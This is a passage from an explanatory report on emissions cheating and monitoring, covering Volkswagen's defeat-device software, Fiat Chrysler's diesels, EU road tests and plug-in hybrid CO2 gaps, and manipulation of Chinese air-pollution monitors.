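The Jetta emitted between 30 and 70 times as much NOx on the road as on the rollers. The official test includes a cold start, which usually raises NOx emissions, whereas the road tests began with the engine warm, so this difference should have made the road figures lower. Unusual driving is also a poor explanation, because the route through central Los Angeles included part of the one that engineers had used in the 1970s to create the official city cycle. The weight of the equipment can't explain the gap, since the BMW carried over 200 kilograms more than either Volkswagen and mostly stayed within the limit.

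The team also drove the Passat nearly 4,000 kilometres from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. Cold nights and rain stopped the gas analyser for about 40 per cent of the distance. Over the rest, the car's emissions averaged six times the limit, but they fell below the limit on flat stretches at a steady 120 kilometres an hour. This made an innocent explanation more plausible, because a weak emission control system could work in easy driving but fail on hills.

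Thompson and colleagues looked for technical causes and found that the Jetta emitted 19 to 90 per cent more NOx while it was burning soot out of its filter, probably because this prevented the NOx trap from emptying. That increase is far too small to explain a factor of 15. They did not name the manufacturers, and they warned against drawing general conclusions from three cars. Thiruvengadam later stressed in *WVU Emissions Research and the VW Saga* that the university never found a defeat device, and that data from three cars could not have identified one.

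### From the 2013 tests to the admission of September 2015

The team tested the cars between March and May 2013 and presented the results at a workshop on 30 March 2014. According to Automotive Fleet, Volkswagen learned of the results that month. In an email that Thiruvengadam reproduces, Oliver Schmidt, who handled the company's compliance with American emission rules, wrote to a colleague, "It should first be decided whether we are honest." He added that if they were not, everything would stay as it was.

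The final report came out on 15 May 2014. The California regulator began its own investigation, and Volkswagen told officials that the cars had a software problem. In December 2014 the company announced a voluntary recall to fix it. The regulator tested recalled cars the following spring and found that their emissions on the road were still too high. The regulator and the EPA then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until the company explained the excess emissions. On 3 September 2015 Volkswagen admitted to both agencies that it had used a defeat device. The EPA made the case public on 18 September.

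The software was in nearly half a million American cars of this type and reportedly in 11 million vehicles worldwide, so regulators had many chances to find it. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015), a briefing for the US Congress, explains why they missed it. Carmakers had to retest some cars after sale, but ran these tests themselves. The EPA tested only a few dozen cars a year at its own laboratory. Both programmes relied on the standard laboratory test, so the software responded just as it had at certification.

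No American rule required road tests of ordinary cars, though the EPA already required them for heavy diesel engines. In 1998, the agency had accused seven manufacturers of those engines of using defeat devices. European governments relied more on official testing before sale, and they had also missed Volkswagen's software.

The road tests established the gap, but proving intent required evidence from inside the car and the company. A broken catalyst or a badly designed engine could not detect when a test was running. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that Volkswagen disclosed a second set of engine settings, intended to run only during certification. German told MPR News that someone must also have tested these settings to make sure the controls came on at the right time.

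The Volkswagen engineer James Liang, whose guilty plea is reproduced in *Information*, said he and his colleagues began designing a new diesel engine in about 2006. They soon realised that it could not both satisfy customers and meet the stricter American limits, so they planned the software. The BMW's results suggest that a diesel could meet the limits in most driving, but the BMW was a larger and more expensive car. In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. A German court convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud in May 2025.

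### How the software recognised a test

Contag and colleagues worked out the details from the software. They obtained copies from Volkswagen's portal for repair shops and from enthusiasts who modify car engines. They also obtained technical documents from Bosch, the German supplier that made the engine computer. They could not be certain that every document was authentic, but they checked key parts against the code. Bosch appears to have written the code, while carmakers chose the numbers that controlled it.

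The central element was a switch called the "acoustic condition", a name that suggests engine noise. When the engine started, the software checked the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. Almost every start fell within the permitted ranges, so the car normally began a journey in its cleaner test mode. The software then looked for signs that the car was not being tested.

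The software checked for an official test by comparing the distance travelled with the time elapsed. Each test has a fixed speed profile, so the distance covered by any given moment is also fixed. The software stored an upper and a lower limit around that distance. If the limits for one test were five and six kilometres after ten minutes, for example, a car that had covered eight kilometres by then could not be taking that test. A typical version stored limits for seven profiles. Once the car had gone outside the limits for all seven, the software switched to road mode for the rest of the journey.

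Road mode used different settings for fuel injection and for the amount of exhaust fed back into the engine. The software could often mistake ordinary driving for a test with little loss, since the car would just run clean for a while, but mistaking a test for ordinary driving could make the car fail. The software therefore only needed to rule out a test before using road mode, and didn't have to identify one with certainty.

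A later version of the software, dated December 2014 and used in the Passat, had ten profiles, some loose enough to match many different tests. Three of them also used the steering wheel angle. A car being tested on rollers doesn't need to steer, so the software ruled out those three profiles if the wheel stayed more than 20 degrees from straight ahead for over a second. The California regulator was already investigating Volkswagen by then.

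Contag and colleagues wrote a program to look for pairs of distance limits in other versions of the engine software. It examined 926 copies and found potential defeat devices of this type in 406, spanning eight years. The presence of the switch doesn't prove that it changed the emissions of every car, but the researchers confirmed that it altered the settings for recirculated exhaust in 247 copies.

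### Fiat Chrysler's diesels

The same study found a simpler device in the Fiat 500X, a small diesel sold in Europe. It used a timer instead of speed profiles. The software cleaned the NOx trap less often once 26 minutes and 40 seconds had passed since the engine started. The European laboratory test of the time lasted about 20 minutes. Fiat Chrysler had said in February 2016 that its diesels had no mechanism for detecting a laboratory test. A timer is consistent with the wording of that denial because it doesn't detect a test, but it has much the same effect.

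In 2017 the West Virginia team of Besch, Chalagalla and Carder published *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Passenger Cars*, which tested diesel Jeep Grand Cherokees and Ram 1500 pickups from the 2014 and 2015 model years. Average NOx on the road routes was 3 to 20 times the limit, according to WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017). The study's summary gives a maximum of about 25 times the limit, for a Ram on the motorway.

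This time the team improved the comparison by recording the speeds from a road route and having the cars repeat them on the rollers, with the same portable instruments. If a car emits much more on the road at the same speeds, aggressive driving is not the reason. However, the rollers did not reproduce hills, so engines worked harder on the road and some of the gap could still have had an innocent cause. Daniel Carder told WVU Today that an absolute comparison was impossible because the United States had no on-road standard for such vehicles. As with Volkswagen, investigators needed access to the software and the company to settle the question of intent. Fiat Chrysler's American company pleaded guilty in 2022 to a criminal conspiracy over these diesels.

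### Europe's road test and its tolerances

Europe had been working on a road test before the Volkswagen scandal. Thompson and colleagues describe two options that a European Commission working group considered promising. One was to generate a random speed profile for each laboratory test, and the other was to drive the car on the road with a PEMS. The Commission chose the road test.

Government tests soon after the Volkswagen scandal showed the need for on-road testing. Britain, Germany and France tested almost 150 diesel models in real driving. About 90 per cent exceeded the NOx limit they had met in the laboratory, by an average factor of more than six, according to a University of Michigan article. Many manufacturers argued that their software was legal because it protected the engine.

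The road test, known as the real-driving-emissions test, became binding for new car models in September 2017. At first, diesel cars could emit 168 milligrams of NOx per kilometre on the road, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80. The road limit fell to 1.43 times the laboratory limit, or 114 milligrams, for models approved from January 2020, and to 1.1 times, or 88 milligrams, for those approved from September 2023.

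Some tolerance is justified, since a PEMS is less accurate than a laboratory and a car near the limit could fail because of measurement error. But measurement error can't justify a factor of 2.1, most of which was a concession to give carmakers time. Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the tolerances in court and won in 2018. The EU's highest court overturned that judgment in 2022 because the cities had no right to bring the case, so it did not decide whether the tolerances were lawful.

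The rules also limit the trips that count:

| Condition | What a valid trip allows |
|---|---|
| Duration | 90 to 120 minutes |
| Roads | Roughly a third each at town, country and motorway speeds |
| Air temperature | −7 to 35 °C |
| Altitude | Up to 1,300 metres |
| Climbing | Up to 1,200 metres per 100 kilometres |

In the harsher parts of these ranges, such as below freezing or above 700 metres, testers divide the measured emissions by 1.6. Two further rules exclude trips with too much or too little hard acceleration.

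By these standards, none of the five Californian routes would have been a valid test, because each took less than 90 minutes in normal traffic. The Mount Baldy route also climbed too steeply, at about 1,700 metres per 100 kilometres. It was the only route on which the BMW exceeded the American limit, so a car with the same weakness could pass the European test.

### Can software learn to recognise a road test?

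Volkswagen's method would fail on the road, because a road test has no fixed speed profile to store. Traffic lights and other drivers make every trip different, and the car has to turn corners. But the limits on a valid trip are public, and software could use them as Volkswagen's used its distance limits, by checking whether the car has gone outside them and so cannot be in a test.

How much a carmaker could gain by cheating depends on how soon the software can tell that the car isn't being tested. Under the old laboratory test, a car on the road could deviate from every stored test profile within minutes and run in road mode from then on. Under the European on-road rules, a short trip doesn't count as a test, but the software can't know at the start that the trip will be short. A flat drive in mild weather could still turn out to be a valid test until it passes two hours. The car would therefore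 have to run clean on most ordinary journeys, which removes most of the reward for cheating. The remaining opportunities are very cold mornings, high mountains, steep climbs, hard acceleration and motorway driving after the second hour.

A greater danger is that software could detect the instruments. A PEMS adds weight and attaches a tube and a flow meter to the tailpipe, which may slightly change the pressure in the exhaust. No published case shows a carmaker using these signs, but Volkswagen's steering-wheel check suggests that a company under suspicion may look for new signs of a test. Roadside sensors that measure the exhaust of passing cars avoid this problem because nothing is attached to the car. However, they measure only a moment of each journey, so they are more useful for comparing thousands of cars than for building a case against a single car.

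Volkswagen has already made cars' emissions depend on temperature. After the scandal, it gave European cars a software update to remove the original defeat device. The update recirculated the full amount of exhaust only between 15 and 33 degrees Celsius and below 1,000 metres. The old European test took place at 20 to 30 degrees. In July 2022 the EU's highest court ruled that this was a defeat device too. It said that a carmaker may use the engine-protection exception only to prevent immediate and dangerous damage, and not if the device would be active for most of the year. The German authority had approved the update, but in August 2025 the court ruled that such an approval does not by itself exempt a manufacturer from compensating buyers.

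The road test can be run well below 15 degrees, so a test in cold weather would expose a window as narrow as that one. But a carmaker that arranges its own certification test can choose a mild day and a gentle route within the rules. So it matters that EU law also lets authorities and accredited outside laboratories test cars already on the road, on days and routes the manufacturer doesn't choose.

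Regulators can also vary the laboratory test. In September 2015 the EPA told carmakers that it might add tests designed to expose defeat devices. A California Air Resources Board (2015) letter shows that by November the state regulator had used a new screening method on larger Volkswagen and Audi diesels. The two agencies issued a second notice of violation on the date of the letter. Carder and colleagues proposed "surprise" speed profiles that regulators would replace periodically. An unannounced profile is as precise as a standard laboratory test, and software can't recognize it by matching a known speed pattern. However, the software can still detect that the car is on rollers if the wheels turn while the steering stays straight.

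Inspecting a car's software can reveal cheating without having to observe it in the exhaust. Contag and colleagues' program analysed a copy of Volkswagen's software in under two minutes on average, far less time than a test on rollers takes. But the program recognised only the kind of device they had already studied. It was not designed to detect the timer in the Fiat, which they had to find by hand.

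## Fuel meters in European cars and certified CO2 figures

Road tests with portable instruments cover only a few cars at a time. To measure carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions more widely, the European Union has required every new petrol, diesel and hybrid car since January 2021 to carry a meter that records how much fuel it burns and how far it drives. The meters show that plug-in hybrids, which have a combustion engine and a battery that owners can charge from the mains, emit several times their certified CO2 on average. Most of this gap comes from an assumption in the certified figures about how much people drive on electricity, so carmakers didn't need a defeat device to produce it.

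### What the meter records

*Coming back to reality* (Dornoff and Zacharof, 2022) lists the totals that the meter keeps over a car's lifetime. Every car stores the litres of fuel it has used and the kilometres it has driven. A plug-in hybrid also stores the electricity it has taken from the grid, and separate fuel and distance totals for each operating mode. For example, it separately counts the kilometres driven with the engine on and with the engine off while draining the battery.

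Nearly all the carbon in the fuel leaves the exhaust as CO2, so fuel use is enough to calculate emissions. The European Commission multiplies litres per 100 kilometres by 22.78 for petrol and 26.31 for diesel to get grams of CO2 per kilometre. A petrol car that burns 600 litres over 10,000 kilometres averages 6 litres per 100 kilometres and emits 137 grams of CO2 per kilometre.

Manufacturers collect the fuel meters' totals when cars come in for servicing or repair, and some cars send them to the manufacturer wirelessly. Since 2023, government inspectors have also read them during periodic technical inspections. Owners can refuse. According to the European Environment Agency (EEA), manufacturers and governments submit the data to its online platform, and the agency links the data to laboratory results for the same cars.

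### The gap in eight million cars

In *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026) analysed meter data from 7.8 million cars first registered between 2021 and 2023. They work for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), which commissioned the West Virginia road tests. They compared each car's metered emissions with its certified figure, then weighted the results by the number of cars registered.

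Conventional cars from 2021, including hybrids that can't be plugged in, emitted 18 per cent more CO2 than their certified figures, and those from 2023 emitted 19 per cent more. Over the three years, the average gap was 9 per cent for Toyota, 13 per cent for Suzuki, and 26 per cent for both Renault and Fiat. The present laboratory test, which began replacing an older one in 2017, has made certified figures more realistic. For cars from 2018, fuel records kept by German drivers showed a gap of 30 per cent under the old test and about 8 per cent under the new one.

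Plug-in hybrids from 2021 emitted 265 per cent more CO2 than their certified figures, or about 3.7 times as much. Those from 2023 emitted 401 per cent more, or 5.0 times as much. In *Smoke screen*, Navas Gohlke and Gimbert (2025), who work for the clean-transport campaign group Transport & Environment (T&E), used the same meter data and found ratios of 3.5 and 4.9. Different averaging methods probably explain part of the difference. Díaz and colleagues calculate the gap for each car and then average the gaps, while T&E's ratio for 2023 matches average real emissions divided by average certified emissions.

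The ratio of on-road to certified emissions has kept rising for plug-in hybrids. T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, published in September 2026, reports that 220,000 plug-in hybrids from 2024 averaged 145 grams of CO2 per kilometre on the road and 24 in the official test. Conventional cars averaged 169 grams on the road, so the plug-in hybrids emitted only 14 per cent less.

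Most of the increase in the ratio of real to certified emissions comes from falling certified figures. Between the 2021 and 2023 cars, real emissions rose by 5 per cent while certified emissions fell by 26 per cent. If real emissions had not changed, the ratio would still have risen by about a third.

Mercedes had the largest gap of any major make by a wide margin. Its plug-in hybrids from 2021 emitted 4.3 times their certified figure, and those from 2023 emitted 7.1 times theirs. Mercedes also made nearly all the diesel plug-in hybrids, which had much larger gaps than petrol ones. But a high ratio can come from a very low certified figure as well as from high emissions. A car certified at 10 grams that emits 100 has a ratio of 10, but it pollutes less than a car certified at 30 grams that emits 130, which has a ratio of 4.3.

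The gap between certified and real emissions weakens EU climate policy because carmakers' CO2 targets use certified figures. Between 2018 and 2023, the certified average for new cars fell by 28 per cent, but Díaz and colleagues estimate that real emissions fell by only 15 per cent. Without fully electric cars, the real figure would have fallen by 1 per cent.

### How an assumption produces the gap

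A plug-in hybrid has no single emission rate, so the laboratory measures it once while it uses the battery and once with the battery empty. Regulators then combine the two values:

certified CO2 = UF × B + (1 − UF) × E

B is the value when the car is using the battery and E is the value when the battery is empty. UF is the utility factor, the share of driving that the rules assume a plug-in hybrid does on electricity. This share comes from a formula that gives cars with a longer electric range a higher utility factor, and nobody measures it for the individual car.

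Suppose a car emits nothing while it uses the battery and 150 grams per kilometre when the battery is empty. With an assumed utility factor of 0.8, its certified figure is

0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 150 = 30 grams per kilometre

If its owner actually drives only 30 per cent of the distance on electricity, it emits

0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 150 = 105 grams per kilometre

The car emits 3.5 times its certified CO2 figure, even though both laboratory measurements are correct and the car behaves the same on the road as on the rollers. The utility factor has the same weakness as an emission factor in a methane inventory, because both use an assumed average in place of a measurement.

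The formula also explains how certified emissions can fall while real ones rise. The average electric range of new plug-in hybrids grew by 25 per cent between 2021 and 2023, which raised their utility factors. A bigger battery saves fuel only if the owner charges it; otherwise, its extra weight makes the car burn slightly more.

### Drivers, cars or the rule

One explanation for the gap is that drivers don't plug in often enough. Physics World's *Real-world tests of hybrid cars show higher-than-expected emissions* reports that researchers in Germany reached this conclusion, at least in part, and recommended incentives for charging. Company cars may contribute, since employees have little reason to plug in at home if their firm pays for petrol but not for home electricity.

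Navas Gohlke and Gimbert attribute part of the gap to the cars. They found that the average utility factor, the share of distance assumed to be driven in the mode that drains the battery, was 84 per cent, while the actual share was only 41 per cent. Even in that mode the engine often started, for instance on hills or at high speed, so only 27 per cent of the distance was purely electric. CO2 emissions in that mode averaged 68 grams per kilometre on the road, against an estimated 8 in the official test.

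These numbers allow a rough estimate of how much each factor contributed. Average real emissions were 135 grams per kilometre, which implies about 180 grams outside battery mode. The table keeps the 180 fixed and changes the other two numbers one at a time.

| Share of distance in battery mode | Emissions in battery mode | Average emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 84%, as assumed | 8 g/km, as in the test | 36 g/km |
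| 41%, as driven | 8 g/km, as in the test | 110 g/km |
| 84%, as assumed | 68 g/km, as on the road | 86 g/km |
| 41%, as driven | 68 g/km, as on the road | 134 g/km |

Correcting only the assumed share of driving in battery mode adds 74 grams to the certified average, and correcting only the emissions in that mode adds 50. Together these exceed the whole gap of 98 because the two effects overlap. The error in the share matters more, but even if drivers had used battery mode as much as regulators assumed, the cars would have emitted more than twice their certified average.

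Navas Gohlke and Gimbert attribute the emissions in battery mode largely to weak electric motors. In this mode, cars emitted 45 grams per kilometre when the electric motor had about 90 per cent of the engine's power, and 105 when it had about 50 per cent. Some of that difference may come from the drivers, because people who choose powerful engines may also accelerate harder.

Neither explanation justifies the rule, because regulators can't make owners plug in but can set the utility factor to match what owners do. Carmakers claim that people now drive more on electricity, but Peter Mock of the ICCT told newmobility.news (2026) that new models were emitting more CO2.

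Carmakers have a financial interest in a high utility factor. *Good on Paper* (LeRaffl, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, explains that a carmaker's new cars must average about 93.6 grams of CO2 per kilometre from 2025 to 2029. A carmaker that misses its target pays €95 per excess gram for every car it registers that year. A lower certified figure for plug-in hybrids can therefore save a carmaker money without any change to its cars.

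### The corrections of 2025 and 2027

The Commission decided to correct the utility factor in two steps. The formula divides a car's electric range by a fixed distance, and the utility factor depends only on the result. Öko-Institut, a German environmental research institute, gives this distance as 800 kilometres until 2024, 2,200 for 2025 and 2026, and 4,260 from 2027. After the first correction, a car needs 2.75 times as much electric range to get the same utility factor.

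Navas Gohlke and Gimbert give the utility factors for a car with a range of 70 kilometres. The table applies them to the earlier example of a car that actually emits 105 grams per kilometre.

| Rule | Utility factor | Certified CO2 | Real emissions as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the corrections | About 0.80 | 30 g/km | 3.5 |
| 2025 correction | 0.54 | 69 g/km | 1.5 |
| 2027 correction | 0.34 | 99 g/km | 1.1 |

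For the plug-in hybrids in the meter data, Navas Gohlke and Gimbert estimate that real emissions would be almost twice the certified figure under the 2025 rule and 18 per cent above it under the 2027 rule. Öko-Institut estimates gaps of about 100 and 40 per cent under the same two rules. On both estimates, the 2027 rule would remove more than half of the gap left by the 2025 rule.

The second correction was due to apply to newly approved models from 29 November 2026. The day before, the Commission proposed postponing it until 1 January 2030 for plug-in hybrids with an electric range of at least 80 kilometres. Tuoi Tre News' *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026) reports that the change would apply retroactively from 29 November, and that member states or the European Parliament could still object. The Commission plans to update the utility factor regularly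 from 2030, using real driving data. Business Quarter's *EU proposes delay to hybrid emissions changes* (2026) reports that the Commission has begun consulting member states through a technical committee. LeRaffl gives 8 December as the date of the committee's vote.

The Commission says the delay will give manufacturers time to invest and encourage them to build cars with longer electric ranges. Germany's carmakers' association, the VDA, welcomed it, particularly for the sake of suppliers. Horse Powertrain, which has a stake in the outcome because it makes engines, had warned of dramatic consequences for European carmaking in *How tighter PHEV utility factor requirements will harm the auto industry*.

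T&E opposes any delay. Its October 2026 report, *Still smoking*, reports that longer electric ranges offset three-quarters of the rise in certified CO2 that the 2025 correction caused in upgraded models. T&E takes this as evidence that corrections push carmakers to improve their cars. But the offset was in certified figures, and longer ranges had not lowered average real emissions between 2021 and 2023. The 80-kilometre condition has the same weakness, because it rewards a feature that cuts emissions only when people charge.

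The delay could save carmakers a lot of money. In the example, the 2025 rule gives a certified figure 30 grams lower than the 2027 rule. About one in ten new cars in the EU is a plug-in hybrid, and a carmaker with that share would lower its fleet average by 3 grams. If it were above its target, it would save €285 per car sold, or €285 million on a million cars.

### How far to trust a meter the carmaker builds

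The fuel meter fails the first condition for an independent measurement, because the carmaker supplies the meter and passes on all the data published so far. A meter that reads low makes the gap between the car's real-world and certified figures look smaller. Manufacturers must show in the official test that the meter's fuel reading is within 5 per cent of the laboratory's. As of 2022, there was no accuracy limit for fuel readings on the road, or for distance readings either in the test or on the road (Dornoff and Zacharof, 2022).

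Dornoff and Zacharof checked the fuel meters in three cars on rollers by collecting the exhaust and calculating the fuel burned from its carbon. On average, the meter in a BMW read 4.7 per cent too high, one in an Audi 1.3 per cent too low and one in a Mercedes 0.9 per cent too low. The errors slightly favoured Audi and Mercedes but worked against BMW. Three cars are too few to judge the industry, but the tests showed no sign of meters rigged to read low.

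A meter error of 5 per cent can't explain plug-in hybrids that emit five times their certified figure. It matters more for conventional cars, where the gap between real and certified emissions is under 20 per cent. But even if Toyota's meters read 5 per cent low and Renault's 5 per cent high, Renault's true gap would still be larger, at about 20 per cent compared with Toyota's 15.

Drivers who log their fuel purchases and distances on the German website Spritmonitor provide a check that doesn't depend on the carmaker. For conventional cars from 2021 to 2023, Díaz and colleagues found a gap of 11 to 12 per cent in these records, compared with 18 to 19 per cent from the meters. If carmakers had set their meters to read low, the meters should have shown the smaller gap. The comparison isn't exact, because Spritmonitor covers mostly private cars and earlier studies found a gap about 8 points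 larger for company cars.

Carmakers would find it hard to dismiss the meters. e-mc2.gr's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds* reports that ACEA, the European carmakers' association, objected that an earlier ICCT study, based on drivers' records, used data that were not fully representative. ACEA said the meters were the only official EU source, and they later showed a larger gap between certified and real-world emissions than the study had.

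The records of how plug-in hybrids switch between modes are harder to check than their total fuel use. An outsider can compare total fuel with petrol station receipts, but the target battery level is available only from the car's computer, so an external instrument can't directly identify the mode. Dornoff and Zacharof could only estimate it by measuring the energy flowing through the battery. The size of the plug-in hybrid gap is therefore better established than how much of it is due to drivers and how much to cars, because that split relies on the mode records.

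### Missing cars

Excluding electric cars, the published data covered about 42 per cent of the 2021 cars, 33 per cent of the 2022 cars and 13 per cent of the 2023 cars. The share was lower for newer cars because they had made fewer visits to a garage. For plug-in hybrids the shares were higher, at 54, 38 and 16 per cent. Díaz and colleagues had to discard 44 per cent of the records for 2023 cars because they lacked essential data, came from cars that had driven less than 500 kilometres or gave an invalid engine type.

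The remaining cars were not a random sample, because wireless data are more likely to come from expensive models. This may explain why the gap for conventional cars from 2023 was about 3 points higher before weighting. For plug-in hybrids, Navas Gohlke and Gimbert's ratio for 2023 fell from 4.9 to about 4 when they adjusted for each model's sales, whereas Díaz and colleagues' weighted figure was 5.0. The exact ratio for that year is uncertain, but both weighted figures are well above one.

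Díaz and colleagues compared the certified emissions of their sample with those of all new cars. After weighting, the averages differed by no more than 1 gram per kilometre. This shows that the sample had the right mix of cars, but not that their owners drove typically. A carmaker that forwarded records only from its most economical drivers would pass the same check. There is no evidence that any carmaker has done this.

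### What Euro 7 changes

The Euro 7 standard, which applies to new car models from 29 November 2026, requires cars to send their fuel data wirelessly to the manufacturer. This should fill many of the gaps in coverage, since collecting the data will no longer depend on garage visits. But the manufacturer will still receive the data first. Fully electric cars are exempt from reporting during the first stage.

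Euro 7 also adds on-board monitoring of pollutants, so excessive emissions can be detected during ordinary driving and not only in occasional road tests. The detailed rules set compliance thresholds for these monitors and for fuel meters. They also cover driver warnings and measures to push drivers to get faults repaired. Carmakers must design cars to resist tampering, including with the odometer and pollution controls. This protects mainly against tampering by owners and garages, since the carmaker writes the software.

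Carmakers will be more tempted to make meters read low if the results start to cost them money. EU law already requires the Commission to assess whether to adjust each company's CO2 targets from 2030 using real-world data. A meter could in principle read correctly on laboratory rollers and low on the road, since Volkswagen's software could distinguish the two. Inspectors could detect this by driving a car fitted with a portable emissions measurement system (PEMS) and comparing the PEMS fuel estimate with the meter reading. In six laboratory tests, Dornoff and Zacharof found that a PEMS differed from the reference method by only 0.4 per cent on average.

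Readings that member states collect at government inspections offer another check, but the EEA had published none of them by June 2026. If it compared them with the manufacturers' records for the same cars, it could find figures that were changed after they left the car, but not a meter that was wrong from the start.

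## Satellites as a check on pollution monitors run by interested parties

Organisations with a stake in the results often monitor air pollution, just as carmakers build the fuel meters that show how far their cars exceed the certified figures. A power station runs the gas analyser in its own chimney, and a city or state runs the monitors that determine whether it meets a national standard. The figures come from real instruments, but the operator can alter a reading, switch the instrument off or clean up the surrounding air for a day. Researchers have found signs of all three, mostly by comparing the monitors' readings with satellite data.

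### Chinese power stations after the limits of 2014

From the end of 2013, China required more than 14,000 firms to publish hourly readings from automatic monitors in their chimneys. In July 2014 the sulphur dioxide limit for existing coal-fired power stations fell from 400 milligrams per cubic metre of chimney gas to 200 in most of the country and 50 in "key regions". These are crowded and heavily polluted areas, mainly around Beijing, the Yangtze delta and the Pearl River delta.

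*Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared the chimney readings with sulphur dioxide measurements from a NASA satellite. Karplus and her colleagues had readings from 256 power stations in four provinces, but the satellite can't separate a power station from its neighbours. They therefore used only the 35 stations that each had at least half of the generating capacity within 35 kilometres, and averaged the satellite data over the circle of that radius around each one. The table gives their estimates of the change at the deadline, converted from logarithms to percentages.

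| Region | New limit (mg/m³) | Change in chimney readings | Change in satellite readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less polluted regions | 200 | −28% | −19% |
| Key regions | 50 | −40% | None |

In the less polluted regions, the satellite showed a smaller fall in sulphur dioxide than the chimney monitors did, probably because the circles contained other sources of the gas. When Karplus and colleagues kept only power stations with at least 70 per cent of local capacity, both measures fell by about 24 per cent. The satellite could therefore detect a real cut of this size.

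In the key regions, where the limit was hardest to meet, the monitors reported a larger cut but the satellite showed no clear change. If satellite and chimney readings had been related as they were elsewhere, the satellite reading should have fallen by about 28 per cent. The margin of error on the measured change runs from a fall of about 17 per cent to a rise of 22 per cent. But the key regions supplied only 190 monthly observations, against 711 from the rest, and the fall in their chimney readings is very uncertain, anywhere from 4 to 62 per cent.

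The power stations may also have cut emissions only where they had monitors. Some chimneys had none, so a manager could move production to a dirtier, unmonitored unit without falsifying anything. The monitors record the concentration of sulphur dioxide, not the total amount, so a station that cleaned its exhaust but burned more coal could report an improvement while emitting as much as before. Neighbouring industry is a less likely explanation because its reported emissions did not rise significantly, but those figures also came from monitors that the companies ran themselves.

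Gaps in the data add to the suspicion. Power stations sometimes stopped reporting, for 19 days on average, saying their pollution controls were not working properly. When reporting resumed, their reported compliance was much better in the key regions but hardly changed elsewhere. Repairs could explain an improvement, but it isn't obvious why they would work so much better where the limit was tighter. Penalties for falsifying data had also historically been lower than those for exceeding the limit.

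Even so, many operators reported their own violations. In key regions, the share of hourly readings within the limit fell from 100 per cent to around 50 per cent after the deadline, and nearly half the power stations still did not comply in June 2016. Karplus and colleagues concluded that manipulation was plausible but far from universal.

### The jump when Chinese cities automated their monitors

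Chinese cities used to report their own number of "Blue Sky Days". According to the conference slides *Strategic Capture Of Monitors* (2026), Ghanem and Zhang found that the cities' results bunched at the cut-off for such a day, much as the Gujarat auditors' readings bunched below the legal limit. The central government then had automatic stations built in nearly every city.

Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem*, measured what happened to reported pollution on the day each city switched. They used a regression discontinuity design, which can be written as

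reported pollution = f(t) + J × D + error

t is the number of days before or after the switch, and f is a smooth curve that follows the weather and the season. D is 0 before the switch and 1 after it, so J is the jump on that day. Suppose a city's reported pollution is rising by one unit a day as winter approaches, and reaches 80 on the last day before automation. The trend predicts 81 for the next day. If the automatic monitor gives 109, the jump is 28. Changing the equipment would not make the actual pollution jump, and because cities switched on different dates, a national event is an unlikely cause.

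The researchers applied this design to 654 stations and found an immediate and lasting 35 per cent increase in reported PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across). The American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022) gives the average increase as 28.2 micrograms per cubic metre, or roughly 30 per cent of the average level after automation. Reported pollution rose in more than 70 per cent of the 123 cities, and the rise was statistically significant in 33. Online searches for face masks and air filters also increased, which suggests that residents had been underestimating the danger.

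The jump alone does not prove that officials had lowered the old figures, because the automatic instruments might read higher than the equipment they replaced. The bunching of Blue Sky Days helps distinguish these explanations, because equipment that reads low would not make results cluster at a political target.

Satellite data help rule out another explanation, that the air around the stations really became dirtier. *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) used remote sensing to track pollution as automation spread across China. Air next to the automated monitors became 3.2 per cent cleaner relative to air farther away.

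### What automation left open

That 3.2 per cent also shows a weakness in automated monitoring. Local governments concentrated their efforts on the areas around the monitors. Residents there did get cleaner air, but a station's reading could be correct for its own street and still understate pollution across the city.

Whoever chooses a monitor's site can gain a similar advantage without reducing pollution. Grainger, Schreiber and Chang used satellite data to show that US states place monitors strategically. China's national stations seem to have the opposite bias, because they tend to be near larger and more polluting plants.

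Automation made it harder to alter readings after the instrument had produced them, but officials could still interfere with the air going in. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) describes how local authorities sprayed water near the sensors to lower the readings. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. They sometimes removed it when the readings became suspiciously low, then put it back when pollution rose.

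In 2016 the central government took nearly 1,500 stations away from the cities and hired six private firms to run them. It paid the firms itself, as the researchers in Gujarat had paid auditors from a central pool. It also gave each firm cities in several provinces, to make it harder for the firm to form close ties with local officials.

But the same firms sold monitoring equipment and services to local governments. Fisman and colleagues compared each city's purchases from the firm that ran its stations with its purchases from the other five. After the reform, the chance that a city would sign a contract with its own monitoring firm in a given quarter rose by 16.6 percentage points relative to the other firms, from a base of 12.5 per cent. Once a city had signed such a contract, its stations reported 3.3 to 5 per cent less pollution. A satellite-based estimate for the surrounding 10 kilometres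 showed no significant change.

This is weaker evidence than the 35 per cent jump, because the satellite-based estimate follows the station readings only loosely and could miss a real improvement of 5 per cent. But the cities' behaviour makes a real improvement less likely. After signing, they shifted penalties for air pollution away from factories within 15 kilometres of a station and towards those 30 to 45 kilometres away, whose emissions should hardly affect the readings. A city cleaning up the air around its stations would have done the reverse.

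The contracts also varied with incentives, as the ski resorts' snow reports did. A Chinese city's party secretary has little chance of promotion after 57, and pollution figures count towards promotion. The increase in contracts came mainly from cities whose party secretary was 57 or younger at the National People's Congress of 2018. Fisman and colleagues found no sign that reported pollution rose before a contract, which it should have if the firms were using high readings to extort business.

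The central government could have barred the six firms from selling to the cities they monitored. Fisman and colleagues suggest such a ban might have discouraged firms from bidding to run the stations.

### One day in six

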